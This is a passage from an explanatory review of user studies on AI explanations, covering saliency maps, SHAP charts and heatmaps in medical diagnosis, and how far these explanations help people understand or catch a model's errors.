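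Jin and colleagues recommend attribution for checking a decision, and counterfactual examples or a plot of one feature against the prediction for people who want a better outcome. This fits the table of four questions, although they arrived at it largely by asking people what they found useful. They also found that counterfactual examples can confuse people, and suggest limiting them to features that the user can control. An applicant would then not be told that being ten years older would have helped. This limit does not account for facts that change together, such as a second loan resetting the months since the last application, so a designer also has to check for those.

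Interviews about mock-ups are better evidence of what people want than of what they would understand. The warning about causality is sensible, but an applicant who reads a general notice that "these factors are not causes" may still not know which conclusion to give up. The chatbot interviews suggest that people need to be told what is wrong with the particular inference they made.

### Data scientists and their own tools

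Professional training does not reliably prevent these mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people in the 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000. Some used SHAP, and others used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate score for each feature, as the invented lender does. All received a tutorial.

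The researchers had built faults into the data. For example, they had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, a common way of filling in missing values, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed a problem. One of the others said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense".

Participants recognised 2.5 of six issues on average, even though the researchers gave credit for any mention of confusion or suspicion. Two of the six were general questions, such as whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work, and most people got those right. The average participant found only one of the four faults in the data. Yet participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the software because it was popular. One said they did not fully understand SHAP values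 but added, "I figure they were showing SHAP values for a reason".

Kaur and colleagues followed this with an online survey of 197 people with experience of machine learning. They asked what the score axis represented in a chart explaining a single prediction. Only 5.6% described it accurately, and 16.4% were partly right. More than half did not understand it at all and often mistook the contributions for the model's predictions. People who used the additive model answered questions about the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP and found the task less demanding. However, the two groups saw different charts of different models, so the additive model's simpler form may not fully account for the difference.

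The researchers showed about half the participants charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable than those who saw the genuine charts, but they rated it just as ready for use and were no more likely to voice suspicions about it.

Participants with more machine-learning experience tended to read the charts more accurately and were less willing to put the model into use. There were exceptions. One participant with two months' experience worried about the jump in the late thirties, pointing out that the people in that group would grow older. Another, with four years' experience, saw no "red flags" in the rearranged charts.

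## How people read a saliency map

A heatmap laid over a picture shows only where the model's output was sensitive to the image, not how the model used that region. If a map highlights the net-pay line on a loan applicant's payslip, the model may have responded to the amount, the currency sign or a crease in the paper. The heatmap still looks easier to read than a chart of contributions, because it has no axis or minus signs.

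*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) shows saliency maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" that look almost the same. A viewer who sees only the husky map may well find it convincing, even though nearly the same map would also have to explain the flute label.

The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that drafts radiology reports from images. Its software can produce a saliency map for a single word of the answer, separating the region linked to "effusion" (a build-up of fluid) from the region linked to "left". In 90.2% of the chest X-rays tested, the highlighted region fell within the area that mattered for the finding. Some of the answers were still wrong because the model found the right region but interpreted it incorrectly.

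People do not reliably tell from a saliency map which concepts mattered more to a model. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), the paper that introduced TCAV, 50 people used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts had mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were roughly as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

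### Comparing the map with one's own

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that viewers start by expecting the AI to judge as they would, which it calls belief projection. In this account, they then compare the AI's saliency map with the one they would have drawn to justify each possible answer. The more closely the two maps match for an answer, the more they believe that the AI gave it.

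An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, included a photograph of a barn with a weather vane. Suppose a viewer knows that the AI labelled it either "barn" or "flagpole" and has to work out which. For each label, the theory calculates:

belief after seeing the map ∝ belief before × exp(−λ(1 − similarity))

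Dividing each result by the total for both labels turns it into a probability. Similarity is 0 when the AI's map and the viewer's own have no highlighted area in common, and 1 when they match. The number λ sets how strongly the viewer reacts to a mismatch, and at zero the viewer ignores the map. The exponential form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that people's tendency to generalize from one thing to another falls roughly exponentially as the two become less alike.

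Suppose the viewer starts with a belief of 0.73 in "barn" and λ is 5. The AI's map mostly highlights the weather vane, so it looks more like the viewer's own map for "flagpole" than the one for "barn".

| | Barn | Flagpole |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before seeing the map | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Similarity to the viewer's own map | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| exp(−5(1 − similarity)) | 0.030 | 0.368 |
| Belief before × exponential | 0.022 | 0.099 |
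| Belief after seeing the map | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The viewer's belief that the AI answered "flagpole" rises from 0.27 to 0.82. If the AI did, the map has exposed a mistake. But the AI may have answered "barn" because of the weather vane, perhaps because many barns in its training photographs had one. In that case, the same map leads the viewer to think a correct answer was wrong.

Swapping the similarities, so that the map covers the building, raises the viewer's belief in "barn" from 0.73 to 0.97. If the AI actually answered "flagpole", the viewer will almost certainly miss the error. The formula has no term for faithfulness, so even a map that accurately shows where the model was sensitive can have this effect.

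Only the difference between the two similarities matters. In this example, the two answers become about equally likely if the AI's map is 0.2 more similar to the viewer's flagpole map than to the viewer's barn map. If the viewer would draw the same map for both labels, the difference is zero and the AI's map does not change the probability of either answer. This probably happens often with closely related categories, such as two breeds of terrier, because the viewer would outline the same dog for either answer.

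### The experiment

Yang and colleagues tested the theory in 2022 on 89 photographs. ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, had labelled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. To make each map, the researchers covered the photograph with 1,000 random masks, one at a time, then averaged the masks, giving more weight to those that left the network more confident of the label they wanted to explain.

Participants had to say which of two labels the network had chosen. One was always the true label. The other was the network's answer if it had made a mistake, and otherwise a label it was likely to confuse with the true one. Forty-one people saw only the photographs, and 46 also saw the saliency maps. Other participants outlined the parts of each photograph that mattered for one of the labels. The average of their drawings stood in for the maps that viewers would have drawn themselves.

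Without maps, people expected the network to give the true label 73% of the time, so the barn example uses that figure as the starting belief. The table shows how often each group correctly predicted the network's answer, as averages calculated from the published regression.

| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Network was right | 86% | 83% |
| Network was wrong | 33% | 47% |

The maps helped people recognise the network's errors, but people with maps still did slightly worse on those errors than they would have by tossing a coin. On 33 of the 89 photographs, people made worse predictions with the map than without it. The overall benefit also depended on the network being wrong two-thirds of the time. At the rates in the table, maps would reduce the number of correct predictions if the network erred on fewer than about one in six photographs, and most products in use presumably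 err less often than that.

The theory's predictions for individual photographs had a correlation of 0.86 with people's answers. This somewhat overstates the theory's accuracy, because the predictions started from the answers of the group without maps. Those answers already varied widely between photographs, so the predictions would have matched to some extent even if the maps had no effect. Comparisons that the researchers registered in advance give better evidence. The full theory predicted people's answers better than their starting beliefs alone did. It also did better than a version that added up the differences between the two maps pixel by pixel, though by a small margin, and better than one in which a closer match did not always count for more.

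The drawings are the weakest part of the test. They came from other people and the researchers averaged them, so the experiment shows that the theory predicts a group's answers, not that any one viewer makes the comparison. The instructions also differed between labels. People drawing for the true label had to enclose the object, while those drawing for the other label marked what they believed the "robot" had attended to. The researchers also excluded 95 of the 160 people who drew for the true label because their outlines were too far from the average. Some careless drawings surely had to be removed, but this rule also removes people who see the picture differently. An even stricter rule, which the researchers had originally planned, gave much the same results.

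The experiment also used only one network and one method of making maps, and it offered only two answers, so any evidence against one counted in favour of the other. When a classifier can choose among a thousand labels, an odd-looking map might just leave the viewer unsure.

A bigger difference from ordinary use is that participants did not know the network's answer. A radiologist normally sees the answer and wants to know whether it is right. Someone who knows the AI's answer was "flagpole" and sees the weather vane highlighted may find the answer more reasonable, because the map matches what they would have drawn for a flagpole. This could help explain why the maps in this experiment made people more suspicious, while *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 studies, found that maps led people to agree with the AI even when it was wrong.

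### Other evidence for the theory

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2022 experiment, but other studies bear on parts of the theory. The 2021 experiment, which had 631 participants, supports the idea that people project their own judgement onto the AI rather than simply think that AI is accurate. Seven raters had said how well they could tell each pair of categories apart. Participants expected the network to classify the photograph correctly more often when the pair was easier. Their predictions for easier pairs were therefore more accurate when the network was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A general faith in AI would not obviously produce this pattern. Yang and colleagues also found that saliency maps weakened it, which suggests that the maps made people consider that the network might not classify the photograph as they would.

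A study using text supports the comparison step. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, asked people to judge whether an AI had correctly answered questions about a passage. Half the answers were wrong. Some participants saw the passage with highlights made by other people, and others saw highlights from standard attribution methods. All believed the highlights came from the AI.

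Participants rated the human highlights as more helpful. For correct answers, they also rated them higher in quality than highlights from integrated gradients, a gradient-based method. Pafla and colleagues suggest that readers approve of a map when it marks the words they would have marked, which they call *explanation confirmation bias*. They noticed this bias in themselves while choosing maps for the study. But the preferred highlights did not lead to better judgements. People who saw them were right about 72% of the answers, against 81% for those who saw integrated gradients, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The results fit the theory but do not test it directly, because the researchers did not ask these participants which words they would have highlighted.

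People also seem to draw conclusions about a model from maps that have nothing to do with it. In an experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), some participants saw maps of whatever stands out visually in an image, which can be calculated without the classifier. They predicted the classifier's decisions less accurately than people who had no explanation. We would expect this if viewers treat every map as evidence of the model's answer.

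The theory is less likely to apply where viewers have no answer of their own to project. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 20 students predict how an AI would classify cases from tables, such as wines described by their alcohol, acidity and other measurements. They chose subjects the students would know little about, and showed them the AI's answer after each case. Students recalled earlier cases with similar values, or learned which way each measurement tended to push the result, rather than comparing the explanation with one of their own. When the explanation showed positive and negative contributions, all of them added up the bars, often looking only at the largest. A loan applicant reading a feature list may be somewhere in between, with some idea of what a lender should care about but no firm view of what the score should be.

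### How the display changes the reading

The theory compares maps as grids of numbers, but people see colours, outlines and shading. Colour seems to affect how hard people find a map to read more than what they conclude from it. In the 2021 experiment, a rainbow-coloured overlay and a version that blurred the unimportant areas gave similar results.

*See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compared three colour schemes for heatmaps. The 455 participants looked at heatmaps and judged whether a classifier's answers were correct. Accuracy did not differ between the schemes, but the study had little chance of detecting a difference because average accuracy was only 51.4%, close to guessing. Participants' average confidence was 73%.

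The 78 participants who reported a visual impairment, mostly colour blindness, were as accurate as the others but less confident, and they found that the task took more effort. The gap in confidence was wider with Cividis, a colour scheme meant for people with colour-vision deficiencies, than with an ordinary blue-white-red scheme. This is weak evidence against Cividis because the participants' impairments varied and were self-reported, but designers should not assume that an accessible palette has solved the problem.

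Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) found a clearer effect of the form of the display in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*. They asked 90 people whether saliency maps matched the objects in photographs, and deliberately chose imperfect maps. A third of the participants saw heatmaps, a third saw contour lines like those on a hiking map, and a third saw masks, which show every pixel above a threshold and hide the rest. For each photograph, participants looked at nine versions of the map, drawn with different settings, and picked those that captured the object well.

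When a map covered the object and a good deal of background, people accepted an average of 4.2 of the nine versions when shown as contours, 3.9 as heatmaps and 2.6 as masks. Contours and heatmaps show which areas are weaker, so people could disregard a faint patch of background, whereas a mask gives every visible pixel the same weight. People also approved less of maps with widely scattered saliency than of concentrated ones, especially when the scattered saliency extended beyond the object.

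Layout also affected people's answers. In early trials, Zhao and colleagues showed one version at a time, and the answers varied widely and depended heavily on the order. They switched to a grid of nine so that people could compare the versions. Users of a real product normally see a single map with nothing to compare it to, so their judgements may be just as unstable.

People were also more forgiving of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little. Across all three forms, they accepted an average of 3.6 versions that covered too much and 2.4 that covered too little, after the researchers controlled for overlap with the object. The 2022 formula does not capture this preference. When each square of a map is either on or off, its similarity measure is the number of shared squares divided by the square root of the product of the two maps' sizes. Suppose a viewer would mark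 16 squares of a grid for "barn". A map that covers those 16 squares and 48 others scores 16/√(64 × 16) = 0.5, and a map that covers only 4 of the 16 scores 4/√(4 × 16), also 0.5. Zhao's participants would probably have preferred the larger map. They were judging how well a map fitted an object, not predicting an AI's answer, but if the preference carries over, the theory underestimates how convincing an overlarge map can be.

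A designer can turn one of these maps into the other by moving the threshold, without changing the model or the attribution values. For maps that extended beyond the object, participants preferred higher thresholds, which remove the background. Zhao and colleagues built a prototype that predicts how likely people are to accept the map at each setting. It could help a designer avoid a confusing display, but it could also help them hide the model's use of the background, which is often the fault a user most needs to see.

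## What user studies of saliency maps found

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested what people learn about an image classifier from saliency maps. The classifier was a convolutional neural network, which recognises objects by combining small visual patterns into larger ones. In a forward-simulation test, 64 participants, all with a technical background, predicted whether the network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs.

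With each photograph, participants saw 12 similar examples from the network's training images. The network had correctly found the animal in six, missed it in three, and reported an animal that was not there in three. Half the participants saw a saliency map beside each example. Half of those with maps and half of those without saw a bar chart of the network's scores for different objects. Nobody saw a map of the photograph they had to judge, so they could only apply what they had learned from the examples.

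Participants who saw maps answered correctly for 60.7% of the photographs, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. The p-value was 0.045, meaning a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 22 such experiments if maps had no effect. Over 14 photographs, the gain is less than one extra correct answer. The bar charts made no significant difference, and neither maps nor charts made people more confident.

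All four groups overestimated the network's accuracy. The researchers had deliberately included many of its mistakes, so it was right about only six of the 14 photographs, but participants predicted a correct result 67% of the time. Averaged over the four groups, participants correctly predicted the network's performance on 79% of the photographs it got right, 47% of those where it reported an animal that was not there, and 37% of those where it missed one. Someone who assumed that the network was always wrong would have scored 57% overall.

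The maps did change what people noticed. For each photograph, participants listed a few features they thought the network was sensitive to. The researchers separated features that a map could highlight, such as ears, legs or a saddle, from general properties such as lighting or background. Features that a map could highlight made up 84% of the answers from people with maps and 55% from people without. For horses, people with maps mentioned legs and tails more often, while people without maps more often mentioned the background and colour.

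But knowing that legs matter is not enough to predict whether the network will find a horse standing behind a fence. That also requires knowing how far the score falls when the legs are hidden and whether a clear view of the head makes up for it. A map of another horse shows neither. The maps of missed animals were especially unhelpful, because they highlighted very little and could not mark what the network had failed to find. Maps also cannot highlight a property of the whole picture, such as poor contrast. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect maps may even have distracted people from such properties.

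### What 68 studies add up to

This study used two animals, one network and one method of making maps, so other combinations might give different results. In *How explainable AI affects human performance*, the psychologist Romy Müller reviewed 68 user studies published between 2016 and 2024. Of these, 47 compared saliency maps with the same kind of AI support without an explanation. Among those 47 studies, 55.3% reported at least one benefit, 70.2% at least one null effect and 29.8% at least one harmful effect.

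These figures add up to 155% because one study can count in all three groups. If maps improved people's performance with photographs of cats, made no difference with dogs and worsened it with horses, the study would count once in each group. The count also gives a gain of two percentage points the same weight as a gain of twenty, and a study with ten participants the same weight as one with hundreds. The 55.3% therefore does not measure the size of the benefit or the probability that maps will help in a new product. Müller warns against reading too much into the percentages. He did not exclude studies for weak methods, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests.

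The review covers performance, such as how accurately or quickly people completed a task and how often they agreed with the AI. Performance includes predicting a model's output, but the review leaves out other measures of understanding and mental models, as well as ratings of trust, so it can't show whether people who performed no better had still gained a more accurate picture of the model.

The results depended more on the task than on the method used to produce the maps. The maps helped people mainly when they needed to know which parts of an image the model used, and rarely when they had to classify the image themselves.

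### Finding a model's bias

The evidence for saliency maps is most consistent when people are looking for a bias. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this with a network that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs labelled with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Some participants saw saliency maps while studying, but none saw them while predicting. The network misclassified half of the photographs, so telling the animals apart was little help in predicting its answers.

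The researchers ran the same experiment with two other tasks. In one, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that people cannot easily tell apart by shape. In the other, a network often confused kit foxes with red foxes. About 240 people took part in each task, roughly 30 for each kind of map and each comparison group. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three tests.

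| What people saw while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Plain gradient map | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Map of whatever stands out visually | 59% | 77% | 56% |

Grad-CAM, which makes fairly coarse maps from a late layer of the network, raised participants' accuracy on huskies and wolves by about 20 percentage points. A highlighted patch of snow shows people the network's rule, which they can then apply to the next photograph without a map. Maps of whatever stands out visually, made without the classifier, did not help, so the benefit came from information about the network and not just from having a coloured overlay.

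Other experiments in Müller's review had similar results. In two of them, people shown maps were less willing to recommend a biased model for sale, although they did not reject it completely. Professional developers told interviewers that they used maps to look for faults, but some stopped looking once they had found one plausible problem in a few images. Maps helped people recognise a model that had learned a misleading association, but not one trained on wrong labels.

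The maps can fail even for misleading associations. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, in which people did little better than guessing, tested one such association. The researchers wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In one version the caption always named the object, and in another it was a random word. They trained a network on each version and tested it on photographs without captions. A network that still recognised the objects must have learned from the pictures.

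For cabs, the networks had relied mainly on the pictures. Yet people who saw maps from the network trained with correct captions thought that the captions had mattered more. The experiment used two methods of making maps, and whenever one led people to the right conclusion, the other did not. The task may have been harder than finding the snow because a map can highlight both the cab and the word, so people have to judge by the strength of the colours which is more important.

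*Visual-TCAV* (2024) reports a similar comparison in which ordinary saliency maps did better, with 72% correct for Grad-CAM and 66% for integrated gradients. Maps that named a concept and gave its contribution scored 98%. However, the researchers appear to have asked an AI model instead of people.

### Predicting the output

The leaf task shows that maps can also help people learn a rule they do not already know. Accuracy rose from 75% without maps to 85% with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of several slightly noisy copies of an image. Plain gradient maps did equally well, though they had not significantly helped with huskies and wolves. Grad-CAM had helped significantly with huskies and wolves, but its smaller gain on leaves was not statistically significant. Its coarse patches are enough to reveal snow, but people probably need finer detail to notice a leaf's veins or edge.

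The studies in Müller's review vary widely on whether saliency maps help people predict a model's output, and none found a benefit under every condition it tested. One possible reason is that people usually see a single map for each image, which may not show whether the network needs all the highlighted parts or only one of them. Suppose a network can recognise a goldfinch from either its head or its wing. A map might highlight both, and the viewer could easily conclude that covering the head would ruin the prediction, even though the wing is enough. The map might look the same for a network that needed both parts.

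Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, developed *structured attention graphs* to show this difference. Their software divides a photograph into 49 squares and searches for small groups of squares that alone give the network at least 90% of its confidence in the full photograph. For 80% of the images in ImageNet, a large standard collection of labelled photographs, ten squares or fewer were enough. The most thorough search found an average of nearly two non-overlapping groups per image.

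The graph begins with up to three groups of squares. Below each group, it shows what remains after removing one square and the network's new confidence, then repeats the process. In the goldfinch example, the head and the wing would be separate starting points, each with high confidence. A large fall in confidence after removing the beak would show that the beak matters when the rest of the bird is hidden.

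To test the graphs, the researchers showed 60 engineering students ten photographs, each with two partly covered versions. The students had to decide which version the network would classify with more confidence. Those with graphs averaged 8.6 correct answers out of ten, compared with 5.3 for Grad-CAM and 5.4 for another heatmap method. Guessing would average five. Students with heatmaps were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers, while those with graphs were more confident when they were right.

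The graphs took longer to read, and part of the benefit came from their interactive display. Students could click on a covered version to highlight the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. In a follow-up with 40 more students, scores fell when researchers removed this feature but stayed above those for heatmaps.

The test suited the graphs very well because each graph listed the network's confidence for partly covered versions of the same photograph. It shows that people can use this information when they have it, but not that they could predict how the network would classify a different goldfinch. Participants in the other two studies had to make such predictions about new photographs.

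### Understanding a model's mistakes

None of the six attribution methods that Colin and colleagues tested helped people with the fox task. SmoothGrad had helped in the other two tasks, but people who used it on the foxes averaged 56%, compared with 60% for people who saw no maps. The differences between the groups were too small to rule out chance.

The researchers' explanation is that a map shows which part of the image the network relied on, but not which feature of that part, such as the length or colour of the foxes' ears. The theory of belief projection also predicts that maps will help little with such similar classes.

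Colin and colleagues checked this by measuring how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, using software that approximates human judgements of similarity. The maps were less useful when the regions looked more alike. By the researchers' measures, the maps for foxes were no less faithful and no more complicated than the rest. But the study used only three pairs of classes, which also differed in other ways, so similarity may not be the only reason some maps were less useful.

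Müller uses the same distinction to reconcile studies in which maps helped people deal with mistakes with those in which they did not. A map can show what went wrong when a network labels a husky a wolf because of the snow, but a map of the face adds little when the network confuses two foxes with similar faces. The distinction does not explain one experiment in the review, in which maps made people worse at working out a network's wrong answer even when a misleading background had caused the mistake.

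### Deciding whether to accept an answer

Users of a finished product usually see the model's answer and decide whether to accept it. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) studied this decision with 320 non-experts in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. Everyone saw a photograph with the network's label and confidence, then decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training photographs with the same label.

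One of the tests used 120 breeds of dog. The network labeled about half of the photographs in the table correctly. Extremal Perturbation searches for the small part of the image that produces the highest confidence in the network's label.

| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Correct when the network was right | Correct when the network was wrong | Labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
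| Nothing | 75% | 42% | 67% |
| Grad-CAM | 78% | 39% | 69% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 79% | 32% | 73% |
| Map of whatever stands out visually | 71% | 46% | 63% |
| Three similar photographs | 80% | 33% | 73% |

People shown Extremal Perturbation maps accepted slightly more of the right labels and considerably more of the wrong ones. They were more willing to agree with the network, but no better at recognising its mistakes. To a layperson who doesn't know the breed, a heatmap covering a dog looks like good evidence for any breed. Similar photographs had the same drawback, because the wrong breed often looked almost identical to the right one.

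Nguyen and colleagues do not report a significance test for the wrong labels alone. Their full set of dog photographs also included some they had altered slightly to fool the network. Across the full set, people who saw Extremal Perturbation maps or similar photographs were significantly less accurate than people who saw only the label and confidence.

Agreeing more readily can still make people more accurate overall if the network is usually right. The researchers used their results to estimate how people would do with an ordinary mix of dog photographs, most of which the network labels correctly. People shown similar photographs would make the right decision 83% of the time. A simple rule that accepts every label above a certain confidence would be right 81% of the time. People shown heatmaps, or only the confidence, would do worse than the rule.

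The results were better for ImageNet photographs, which show many everyday objects that people can recognise for themselves. On the ordinary mix of photographs, people with heatmaps would beat the confidence rule by an estimated six to eight percentage points, compared with four for people who saw only the confidence. Heatmaps made without the classifier produced a gain in the same range as the real ones, so the gain is weak evidence that people learned anything about how the network reached its answer.

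Similar photographs helped people more than heatmaps did on ImageNet, perhaps because people could see that the bird they were judging lacked the colours of the species the network named. Eleven machine-learning researchers who took the same test also did better with similar photographs, getting 77% right compared with 68% for Grad-CAM heatmaps. That result needs repeating because the two groups had only five and six people.

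In the studies reviewed, maps seldom improved people's own classifications. The clearest gains came from studies that compared people's performance with random guessing, a baseline that almost any useful information would help them beat. Training was an exception. In two studies, people learning to tell similar categories apart were shown maps with the feedback on their answers, and they later classified new images more accurately.

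### Why automated scores did not predict usefulness

User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers more often use automated scores to compare saliency maps. In the *pointing game*, a map earns a point if its strongest pixel lies inside a box a person has drawn around the object. The *deletion* test covers pixels in the order the map ranks them and measures how quickly the network's confidence falls. A rapid fall suggests the map highlights pixels that affected the network's output.

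Nguyen and colleagues calculated how well the pointing game and two other measures of overlap correlated with how often people made the right decision. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. The correlations for Grad-CAM on ImageNet were between 0.15 and 0.22. In every other comparison, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. Colin and colleagues found no sign that methods with better deletion scores produced more useful maps. In the tasks where maps helped, some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful.

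Overlap is a poor guide. A map scores high for covering the dog, but the user can already see the dog and needs to know whether the breed is right. Worse, a map that correctly showed the network's reliance on snow would score low because the snow lies outside the box. The deletion test avoids this problem by measuring the map against the network, but it doesn't measure whether people can understand the map or work out which property of the highlighted area affected the prediction.

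Faithfulness may still matter despite these weak correlations, because different methods also produce maps that look different, and their scores may differ only slightly. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied faithfulness alone. They invented the data and the classifier, so they knew exactly which part of each line chart determined the answer. The highlighting on the chart overlapped with that part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group.

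The 200 participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback and then 20 without. People did worse with 70% overlap than with 100%, but reducing it to 55% made no further difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Less faithful highlighting mainly reduced the number of people who predicted well, instead of making everyone slightly worse. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants did well. Some of those who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used.

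So a large loss of faithfulness can harm understanding, while a small improvement in an automated score may make no difference to users. The threshold may differ for photographs, where people have their own expectations. Baer and colleagues chose line charts to keep people from relying on such expectations.

### Newer vision models

Most of this evidence comes from older kinds of network. Of the 68 studies in the review, 43% used a version of ResNet, 21% used VGG and 13% used Inception, all designs from the mid-2010s. Many newer systems use vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them. Recent studies include too few comparable tests to establish whether the pattern seen in older networks holds for these models.

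Users may face new difficulties with transformers that explain a classification by giving credit to parts of the object, such as a bird's wing. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) painted over a part with a plain colour and found that existing models still gave it 75% to 95% of its original credit. That evidence must have come from elsewhere in the image. A user who saw the wing highlighted would naturally assume that the model had relied on it, and would often be wrong. The researchers also built a model that processes each part separately, which reduced the remaining credit to 3%. These explanations are part of the classifier itself, so the figures do not apply directly to heatmaps that other software makes afterwards.

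Other recent work measures something other than performance. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) compares maps from older networks, transformers and a newer design called Mamba with records of where people looked. A close match may make a map seem plausible, but the results on overlap give little reason to expect it to help anyone. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes a study in which 65 graduate students rated whether maps gave enough information and whether they trusted the classification. Such ratings can't show whether their trust was justified.

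In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who saw concept-based explanations were right 75% of the time, and those who also saw saliency maps were right 81.7% of the time. The p-value was 0.09, so the evidence that adding the maps helped is suggestive at best. The study tested maps as an addition to another explanation, and Müller's review found more promising results for that use.

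*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a model that answers questions about documents and highlights where it found the answer. Participants could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, and could usually recover the correct answer from the highlighted areas alone. They said they would still double-check answers with strong-looking evidence, but the results for dog breeds are a reason to test that by observing what people do.

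Here the reader mostly needs to know where the evidence is, because it is text they can check. If the invented lender's model took an applicant's income from a payslip, a highlight on the gross-pay line would show a loan officer that the model had used the wrong figure.

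## How doctors use explanations

People who did not know a dog's breed could not tell whether a heatmap supported the network's label. Doctors should be better able to judge a heatmap of a chest X-ray. They know that pneumonia is a lung infection, so a heatmap that highlights the bones should look wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration relies on this kind of knowledge when it asks developers to make a model's logic transparent enough for clinicians to review.

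### A biased model and 457 clinicians

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians notice when a heatmap shows that a model is bad. The participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. In an online survey, they reviewed the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of nine patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged the likelihood of three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

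The first two cases came without AI and provided a baseline. The next six came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The last case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague, according to The Hospitalist, a news magazine for hospital doctors. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the predictions alone and 226 to see heatmaps as well.

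The table shows their accuracy. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| AI support | Correct diagnoses | Change from baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model, prediction only | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, prediction only | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
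| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Each patient required three judgements, so biased predictions shown without heatmaps caused about one extra wrong answer for every three patients. Heatmaps reduced the loss by an estimated 2.3 points, about a fifth, but this could be chance. The interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the study rules out a full recovery but not a useful effect. With the standard model, the heatmaps' apparent advantage was 1.5 points, and the two intervals overlap heavily.

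The faults in the biased model were meant to be obvious. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one example, a heatmap that highlights the bones of the chest and spine because bone density indicates a patient's age. The patient in the example did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice the problem and stop relying on the model. The biased predictions mainly reduced specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed conditions that patients did not have.

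Differences in the tasks and examples may explain why this result differs from that of the experiment with huskies and wolves, where maps of the snow helped people recognise a similar fault. Those participants had to predict the network's answers, and they studied several labelled examples before each test. Jabbour's participants saw only three biased predictions alongside three sensible ones, and they had to diagnose a patient, which they could do without asking what rule the model followed.

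The survey also differed from hospital work, where clinicians can examine a patient again or ask a radiologist. The participants had a median age of 34, younger than the profession as a whole, and imaging specialists might have understood the heatmaps better. These are reasons to expect different results on a ward, but they don't explain why participants accepted a prediction based on bones when they knew where the lungs were.

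### What an explanation adds to the prediction

Many studies appear to report more favourable results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. Of these, 37 included attribution methods, usually heatmaps. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and 23 of the 34 that measured diagnostic decisions reported a benefit.

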